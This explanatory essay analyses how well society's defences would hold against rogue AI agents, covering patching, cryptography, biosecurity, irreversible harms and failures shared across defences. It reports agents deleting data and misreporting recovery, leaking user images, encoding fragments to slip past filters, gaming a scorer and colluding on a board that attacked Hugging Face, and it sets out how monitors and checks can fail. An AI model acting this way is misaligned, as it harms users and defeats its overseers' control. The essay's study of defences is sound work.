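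Talos expects the flood to subside once AI has worked through the old code. Defenders could then approach the bottom row of the table, where an attacker must search very hard to find a new flaw. But programmers keep writing code, and each improved model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Ajeya Cotra of METR similarly doubts that better security alone can protect the environments where developers test agents. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying on it a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months.

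### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

The slowest steps come after discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to search important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public record of what it finds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 2 November:

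| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Model reports a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside reviewers check it | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirm it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic marks it as disclosed to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| Anthropic marks it as fixed | 217 |

Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". Over the same two months, findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned that others would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

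The record understates the fixes, though. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number Anthropic had marked as fixed. The record also omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. By late November, confirmed patches had reached 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That was still only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

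Anthropic could fix 18,000 problems in its own systems because it controls them and can pay people to do the work. But open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some of the reports they receive waste their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic is also short of reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

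A fix protects a computer only once the owner installs it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list after a fix became available, and that about 8% remained open after a year. Once a fix is published, attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier.

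Phones and browsers that update themselves do much better than this, while old hospital equipment can do much worse. But a faulty automatic update can disable many machines at once, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Releasing an update in stages limits the damage but leaves the last group exposed for longer. If attackers start to exploit new flaws within hours, companies will have to update faster and accept more risk of a faulty update.

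Defenders may not keep their head start for long. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They thought organisations had only months to prepare, and they were especially worried about places such as hospitals and water treatment plants. Some of the companies sell the tools they recommended, but the time limit is plausible. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Capabilities that only a few trusted companies have today will probably become cheap for everyone else.

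A rogue agent running on a widely sold model would therefore find little to exploit where software makers had searched thoroughly for flaws and users had installed the fixes, but much more at a small organisation that was a year behind in installing them.

### A weakness in the internet's locks

Cryptography is an extreme case, because a handful of algorithms protect most internet traffic. Someone who finds a weakness in one may be able to attack every system that uses it, while defenders have to replace the algorithm everywhere.

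In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

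Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had called the discovery new and valid. The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said it affected algorithms in current use, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

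Defenders were lucky that the first known discoverers were companies willing to report the problem, and that a replacement already existed. Governments had spent years preparing post-quantum cryptography, a set of algorithms meant to resist future quantum computers, and the joint statement says the new US standards do not share these weaknesses. In July, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its algorithms.

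The replacement will still take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Even these companies, which are rich, technically skilled and fully informed about the danger, need months. An executive order had already moved the US government's deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Organisations first have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, and some equipment can't be updated.

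Ordinary users should have an easier time. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic, and he expected people with automatic updates to get the protection without doing anything. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies promise to help organisations that have to switch. These companies run much of the internet's infrastructure, so they can protect many customers at once.

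New encryption algorithms can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A company that switches to the new algorithms in 2027 will protect what it sends from then on, but adversaries may eventually read any earlier messages they copied.

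The new algorithms may need replacing too. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures that nobody yet depended on. Finding a weakness at that stage takes much less work than replacing an algorithm in millions of machines. For systems already in use, Otto reports NSA advice that being able to replace an algorithm easily is just as important as the algorithm's strength.

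A lone agent that discovered a mathematical weakness in the algorithms that protect bank payments could not immediately empty accounts. It would usually need to intercept the right traffic, do whatever computing the attack required and get past the other checks on a payment. These steps give society some protection. But if the agent published the method, anyone with enough resources could try it, and nobody could replace the algorithms in time.

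### Protecting everyone from one release

An infectious disease copies itself, so starting an outbreak costs the same however many people eventually fall ill, but the cost of protection rises with the number of people protected. At $10 a person, a vaccine for the whole world would cost about $80 billion, not counting delivery. Covid-19 showed how slow protection can be even when governments spend freely. Regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Fully vaccinating half the world took roughly another year.

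Before a release, though, the attacker faces a series of difficult stages. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, repeatedly attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s and killed nobody with them. An AI agent would also need people or automated laboratories to do the physical work, and any of them might refuse, make a mistake or call the police. But AI could raise the chance of success at several stages at once, which is how the overall chance rose from 8% to 59% in the earlier example.

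One of those stages is obtaining genetic material. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders by checking what is being ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening costs very little compared with a pandemic, and it works whether the order comes from a person or an agent. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so rules that cover every supplier would be worth much more than rules that cover most of them.

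Screening software also has flaws. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported one after working privately with suppliers for months on a fix. This gave defenders the same kind of head start as the cryptography discovery did, but they had far fewer systems to update.

Early detection would help after a release. Health authorities can look for unusual diseases in hospital patients, sewage and samples from air travellers. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected 15 days sooner has one thirty-second as many cases when it is found. Tracing contacts and isolating patients might be practical then, but would not work later. Early detection only helps if officials act on it, however, and they may hesitate to close an airport because of a few odd samples.

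Better indoor air, one of the measures Buterin proposes, could slow an airborne disease before anyone had identified it. Ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light can remove or disable germs in the air. Because infections multiply with each round, a single release can be very dangerous, but even a partial defence can prevent many cases. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. One case would then lead to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halved transmission, that round would have only about 58.

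Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions are useful here. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so a society could reach the point where further spending strongly favours defence without protecting every person perfectly. Present defences are probably well short of that point. Cleaner air does little about diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, and is hard to provide in private homes, where people infect their families.

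Cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu, which gives employers and schools a reason to pay for it even if there is never an attack. But refitting buildings would take years, and a fast-spreading disease can reach most countries within weeks, so the work has to happen before an outbreak.

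## Which harmful actions cannot be undone?

Most of society's defences work only after something has gone wrong. Fraud teams trace payments that have already been made, and courts award damages for past injuries. This is usually sensible, because most mistakes are cheap to fix. A shop that makes 10,000 sales a day and gets ten of them wrong will spend much less on ten refunds than on checking every sale in advance.

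Detection and repair fail when one act does all the harm and nobody can repair it. The time it takes to stop the agent then makes no difference, so the sum for steady losses no longer helps. A better one for a single act is:

expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance that nothing blocks it × (harm − amount recovered)

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to wipe a company's records, the company's safeguards miss one attempt in 20, and the records are worth $10 million. The expected loss is $500. A backup that recovers 90% of the value would cut this to $50, and so would safeguards that missed only one attempt in 200. An alarm during the agent's preparations would also help, and there may be time for one because the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent most of two days preparing before they got in.

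### Grades of harm

A harm is reversible if someone can restore what was there before. It is compensable if the original is gone but money or a substitute leaves the victim about as well off, as when an insurer replaces a stolen van. If neither is possible, it is irreversible.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on weighing costs and benefits under uncertainty, notes that there are many degrees of irreversibility. For example, people who clear an ancient forest may later grow one that looks just like it but has different ecological features. The degree can also depend on what the owner did beforehand, since a command that would ruin a company without a backup may be only a nuisance to one with a good backup.

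| Action | Grade | Last chance to prevent lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database with a separate, working backup | Reversible | After the deletion, while the backup survives |
| Deleting the only copy | Compensable if someone can recreate the records or money can replace their value | Before the command runs |
| Making private data public | Irreversible once a stranger has seen or copied it | Before the data leaves, or before anyone opens it |
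| Copying a model's weights | Irreversible once the copy is out of reach | While the file is still leaving |
| Recording encrypted messages | Irreversible if the encryption later fails | Before the sender transmits them |
| Killing someone | Irreversible | Before the fatal act |
| Releasing something that reproduces | Usually irreversible | Before the release, or very soon after |

### Deleted records

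On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, ran a deletion command on the wrong server. He noticed within a second or two, but the command had already deleted about 300 gigabytes of live data. None of GitLab's five methods of backing up or copying its data was working properly. The company recovered because the same engineer had happened to make a copy by hand six hours earlier. Customers permanently lost the changes they had made after that copy, including about 5,000 projects.

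An AI agent made a similar mistake in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it wiped his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restoration worked. If he had believed the agent and started again, he would have made a reversible harm much worse.

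A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete the backup too. The owner also needs to test it, as GitLab found. If no copy exists, the harm depends on what was lost. A shop that loses its sales history can put a price on the loss, but researchers who lose 40 years of measurements from a medical study can't go back and measure the same patients when they were young.

### Leaked images, stolen weights and stored messages

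In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of the data came from ChatGPT users. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI found 53 instances in which agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of having OpenAI train its models on their data.

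The agents posted the images at unlisted links, so a stranger would have needed the address to find one. Oreskovic (2026) also reports in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that OpenAI had stored the images in anonymised form and did not say whether they showed real people. By 25 September the hosting companies had removed most of them but not all.

The host's removal of the image probably undid most of the harm if nobody had opened a link to it first, but it undid very little if somebody had saved a copy. The host's records may not show which happened. Anonymising an image doesn't help much either if it shows a recognisable face, because the person can't change their face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe incident involving the company's models, even though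 Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords.

The last reliable chance to prevent the leak came before the images left OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could have kept users' images away from agents that had a route to the internet, or scanned what the agents sent out. But a filter that looks for pictures might miss one that an agent had broken into encoded fragments. Oreskovic also describes a *New York Times* report that the agents did something similar in July, when they created nearly a million shortened web links containing encoded fragments that could together function as a computer program.

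Stolen model weights are equally hard to recall. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but many people had already downloaded them. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can cancel, stolen weights keep working on any computer that can run them. However, they lose value as better models appear, and running a very large model requires expensive hardware.

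Copying takes time, which gives the owner a last chance to intervene. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take about nine days. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limits also slow legitimate transfers, so staff have to plan around them.

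Recorded messages may cause harm decades later. American codebreakers began studying intercepted Soviet telegrams in 1943. By 1949 they had read enough of the wartime messages to identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Weaknesses discovered in current encryption could expose today's stored messages in the same way. Suppose a hospital sends a medical record that should stay private for 30 years, and the encryption fails after 10. The record is then exposed for the other 20 years, which the hospital could have prevented only before sending it.

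### Deaths and living things

Courts award damages for a death, but the money goes to the survivors. The US Department of Transportation values a life at over $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. That figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. An earlier model contained some of the same faulty software but also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevented a dangerous beam. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. An interlock could have prevented the overdoses at the last moment, even if nobody had discovered the fault.

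Living things can multiply after a release, so the harm grows while people look for a remedy. In 1935 Australian scientists released about 2,400 young cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, spread across northern Australia, and may now number 200 million. People have sometimes reversed such a spread, as when they cleared rats from small islands and eliminated smallpox in a ten-year worldwide campaign. But smallpox infected only humans, who were easy to find and vaccinate, and it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before the campaign succeeded.

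### The value of waiting

Economists studying dams and forests worked out how to treat permanent harm. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting a project, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks. Nobody can preserve a valley once a developer has flooded it, but a developer who waits can still flood it next year, when biologists may have learned what lives there.

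Suppose a dam would bring in $100 million if work starts now, or $80 million if it starts in a year. There is a 30% chance that a plant growing in the valley will lead to a medicine worth $250 million. If it doesn't, the undisturbed valley is worth nothing. A one-year survey will show which is the case.

- Building now is worth $100 million.
- Deciding now to preserve the valley forever is worth 0.3 × $250 million = $75 million on average.
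- Waiting for the survey is worth (0.3 × $250 million) + (0.7 × $80 million) = $131 million on average.

An ordinary comparison between building and preserving would favour the dam. But waiting for the survey is worth $31 million more than building now, even though the delay takes $20 million off the dam's value. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. Without the survey, waiting would be a mistake, because the developer would know no more after a year and would build anyway, for a return of $80 million. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) makes the general point that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

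But waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where the planet keeps warming while governments collect evidence. The value of waiting may also be small in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that accounting for it mattered much less than correctly estimating the forests' ordinary value.

Making an AI agent wait an hour before it deletes a database usually does almost no harm. Somebody might discover in that hour that the deletion is a mistake, but only if the owner has arranged for a person to review it.

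### Inventions that nobody can recall

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that gaining knowledge can be irreversible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can go back in the urn, because nobody can "un-invent" a technology.

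Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists did not know this before they did the research, so he thinks humanity was lucky.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

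- Governments can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
- Countries have no reliable way of solving global problems together, particularly when vital security interests are involved.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A rogue AI agent would add to the danger because it could use a black-ball technology without hating anybody, simply because the technology was useful for its task.

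Bostrom thinks a general defence would need far stronger policing and global government, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. The best criticism of his argument is that this remedy could backfire. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppressive governments radicalise people, so the surveillance could create more of the would-be destroyers it was supposed to catch. His example is a scientist in the novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is brutalised during the Cultural Revolution and invites aliens to invade Earth, but a fictional case can't show how large the effect would be. A world government with that much power might also be very hard to remove, in which case the remedy would be irreversible too.

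Ćirković also objects to the urn metaphor because it makes invention look like pure luck, when researchers can often tell where a line of work is leading. He proposes that they map possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and avoid developing them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in the journal *Science*. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought making one would take at least another decade.

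The scientists feared that immune systems would struggle to recognise a mirror bacterium, because many immune defences depend on the shapes of natural molecules. Viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and other predators might not be able to digest it. If it found enough food it could use, it might spread through soil, water, plants and animals. Drugs might protect some patients, but the scientists saw no way to protect entire ecosystems. They considered building the bacterium so that it would die outside the laboratory, but worried that human error or deliberate tampering could defeat this safeguard.

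They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. Some of the 38 had previously worked towards mirror cells themselves. Waiting is the better choice because scientists give up fairly little and can still change their minds later. In the meantime, chemists can make individual mirror molecules for use as medicines without building a living cell.

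The case is encouraging, but it was easy in some respects. The scientists saw the danger years ahead, few laboratories had the skills, and no company depended on the product. Bostrom recounts that in the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard also tried to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions, but several governments went on to build bombs.

### What human extinction would require

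The most irreversible outcome is human extinction. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could bring it about and published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

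The team looked at three ways in which an AI might try:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, people are too numerous and too spread out.
- **Disease** is a plausible threat. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
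- **Heating the planet** with carbon dioxide would leave some habitable places. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would not, and that is less than the weight of plastic people make each year.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It would have to hide its actions and persuade people to help it. Finally, it would have to keep operating without people as society collapsed. Vermeer thinks none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

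The known agents of 2026 fell far short of this. They acted to raise their test scores, had access only to computer systems, and depended on servers and power stations that people run. Defenders can also intervene at each condition, for example by inspecting chemical plants.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) replies that an AI could take control without first killing everyone, and would then have as long as it liked to cause extinction. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million. An AI in control could also keep people working for it until it no longer needed them, which would remove the fourth condition. As for the third, the Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges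 and hire people.

The comparison with Rotterdam is imperfect because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities, and an AI agent has no army. The country also regained its freedom five years later because others kept fighting. But if an AI controlled every country, there would be no outsiders left to fight, so the Observatory's main point still holds. RAND's four conditions are for extinction, and an AI could do permanent harm without meeting them all. Vermeer's team deliberately excluded catastrophes that left survivors, so its results can't usefully limit estimates of what one agent might do.

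Experts' estimates of the danger differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists guesses at the chance of catastrophe from 10–25% (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20% but says that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess".

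The policy dispute is partly about the value of waiting. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting the development of dangerous AI until it can continue safely, while keeping today's safe applications. Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, a halt makes sense if building superintelligence can't be undone and researchers would learn a lot about controlling it in the meantime. It makes less sense if they can learn only by building more capable systems, or if some developers ignore the halt.

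### Checks before an act and their costs

Most irreversible actions by an AI agent would be far more ordinary than extinction, and engineers already know several ways of preventing them. The simplest is a delay. Amazon's cloud service doesn't let customers destroy an encryption key immediately, because any data locked with that key would become unreadable. They have to schedule the deletion at least seven days ahead and can cancel it before then. But customers with a good reason to destroy data quickly, such as protecting somebody's privacy, have to wait too.

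Two-person approval takes more staff time. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Having even one person review every action would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. If only 20 of the actions are irreversible and the company can identify them, two reviewers could each check all 20 in 40 minutes.

The difficult part is identifying which actions cannot be undone. A command that destroys a key is easy to recognise, but posting a picture to a hosting site looks like routine work. Reviewers also lose concentration. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who sees 20 a day will meet a harmful one about once in 500 working days, and may by then be approving everything. Airport security partly solves this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep staff alert. The second reviewer also needs an independent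 source of information, which Bybit's approvers lacked.

An AI reviewer is much cheaper than a human one, which makes it practical to check every action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot (the company's name for an always-on agent) acts. However, an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent. A sensible compromise would be to have AI check every action and send the few irreversible ones to a person.

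Physical separation doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An agent can't erase a disk in a locked cupboard, or operate a valve that only turns by hand. But separation is inconvenient. A company that disconnects its backup after copying its files each night can lose up to a day's work, and an agent with no internet connection can't do many of the jobs people want from it. Separation can also fail if people carry devices or files into the isolated system. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on USB drives, and damaged about a thousand centrifuges.

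All these checks can do harm in an emergency. One person should be able to cut the power to a burning machine without waiting for a second signature. Nuclear power stations deal with this by making reactors easier to stop than to start. One operator can shut down a reactor at once, while restarting it takes much longer and needs more people's agreement. The same rule would suit most AI agents, since a paused agent can usually resume its work later. But stopping an agent that controls a patient's ventilator could be fatal, so the hospital would need a nurse or a simpler machine ready to take over before anyone switched the agent off.

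## Does the limit hold when there are millions of agents?

Checks that stop 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful actions would satisfy a company that runs one agent, but might not be enough for a society that runs millions, because harmful actions will get through much more often. A limit on the damage from a typical failure therefore does little to limit the damage from the worst failure of a year.

### A billion tasks a day

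The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world's AI agents carry out a billion tasks a day, and in one task out of a billion the agent attempts something that would be a disaster if nothing stopped it. That makes one attempt a day, or 365 a year. Each attempt has to get past four defences, such as the developer's monitoring, the hosting company's alarms, the target's security team and its backups. Each defence misses one attempt in ten. If their misses are unrelated, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past all four. The chance of a disaster is then about 4% a year, or one disaster every 27 years on average.

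Now suppose that a tenth of each defence's misses share a cause that defeats all four at once. Each defence still stops nine attempts in ten, so a company that tested them one at a time would notice no difference. But this common-cause failure alone lets through a tenth of a tenth of attempts, or 1 in 100. That leads to three to four disasters a year, about a hundred times as many as if the four defences failed independently.

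Safety engineers use much the same calculation for equipment such as emergency valves. If each of *n* defences misses a share *m* of attempts, and a share *β* of those misses comes from the common cause, then

share that gets through ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]ⁿ

In the example the first term is 1% and the second is less than 0.01%, so four defences with this flaw are no better than two that fail independently. Extra defences shrink only the second term, so a fifth would prevent less than 1% of the disasters, while halving *β* would prevent about half of them.

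Engineers commonly assume that *β* is between 1% and 10%. Those values describe equipment that fails by accident. A capable agent could search for a weakness that the defences share, so the right figure for agents may be higher. That weakness could be a stolen administrator password, or a supplier or AI model that several defences rely on. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that companies need overlapping but independent controls, and should expect agents to attack the controls themselves.

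The result also depends heavily on how often tasks turn harmful:

| Tasks that turn seriously harmful | Attempts | Disasters if the four defences are independent | Disasters if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 365,000 a year | About 37 a year | About 3,700 a year |
| 1 in a billion | 365 a year | One every 27 years | 3 to 4 a year |
| 1 in a trillion | One every 3 years | One every 27,000 years | One every 270 years |

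Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or what *β* is for society's defences. Most of the measurements come from tests that encourage bad behaviour. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 runs of seven models that had internet access, with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. It found 19 actions outside what the agents were supposed to do, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. That rate is far higher than one in a billion, but few of those actions could have caused a disaster, and most customers don't run agents under such conditions. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but calculating a rate would also require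 the number of tasks the agents carried out.

Experience can rule out some combinations. If the true average were three to four disasters a year, a year with none would have only about a 3% chance. If *β* were 1% instead of 10%, the average would be about 0.4 a year, and two years out of three would have no disasters. One year without a disaster is therefore good evidence against the first case and almost no evidence against the second, provided that agents really did a billion tasks a day that year.

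The example leaves out the repairs people make after a disaster. If a shared weakness caused one in January, people might fix it by March, which would lower the yearly average. In the example, attempts also arrive one at a time. If a faulty update to a popular model set off a year's worth of attempts in one afternoon, the people who investigate alarms would have 365 to deal with at once, and they would miss a larger share of them.

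### A few events make up most of the loss

Losses from cyber incidents vary too widely for a count of disasters to measure the damage. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that most direct losses reported by companies were around $0.5 million, but extreme ones could reach $2.5 billion. NotPetya caused $10 billion in losses, as much as 20,000 typical incidents.

Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are common enough to dominate the total. People's heights are not heavy-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010) measured the size of data breaches by how many people's records they exposed. They found that, among the larger breaches, the share exceeding size *x* was proportional to x^(−0.7).

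Under this rule, breaches ten times as large are about a fifth as common, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much to the total number of people exposed as the step below it. With ten times as many breaches, the largest would typically expose about 27 times as many people. If harm from AI agents followed the same rule, a tenfold increase in agents would make the worst incident of the year far more than ten times as bad.

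Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest (2016) found a less extreme tail in ten years of US breaches, and no sign that breaches were getting bigger. The sizes fitted a log-normal curve, which still produces occasional very large breaches. But its average settles as more data comes in, which never happens under Maillart and Sornette's power law. That power law must also stop holding at some size, because a breach can't expose more people than there are.

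Both results mean that ordinary incidents are a poor guide to the total damage. We can't tell from either one which curve fits AI agents, because the known cases of 2026 are few and nearly all did little damage. A harmless technology could produce that record, but so could the early years of a technology whose damage is heavy-tailed.

### How one agent's board drew in 1,200

So far each attempt has come from a different agent acting alone. But agents meant to work separately can start communicating, as OpenAI's did in May 2026. On 12 May, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on a server where OpenAI's agents collected software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own.

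OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit of leaving notes grew out of that training. It later reviewed one training run for the model behind most of the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, in which agents shared data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

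The board that led to the Hugging Face attack began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked others for help. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task appeared. The first was running short of computing budget, so it handed its accumulated work to the second, which had more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The second agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point done work that traced back to the second agent. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

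About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. More than 90% of those joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the board's research on cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

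Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents joined steadily rather than all at once. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

Not every agent did what the others wanted. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes an agent that started one of the board's risky experiments and agreed to take a turn, then backed out to protect its own run. Others hesitated but gave in after a coordinator pressed them to keep their promise.

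Other groups of agents wouldn't necessarily behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board. Those that did were mostly copies of one very persistent model. Many had impossible tasks, and all were trying to fool the same scorer. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and more time to reason were more likely to take part. It hasn't published the instructions it gave them, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't judge how much the instructions contributed.

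A bank's payment agent and a hospital's scheduling agent usually don't share a server or a goal, and would have little to offer each other. But the case weakens the premise that one instance has few resources. The agent that started the board had a small budget and a task it couldn't do, and within days hundreds of other agents were working on its problem.

### What the agents left behind

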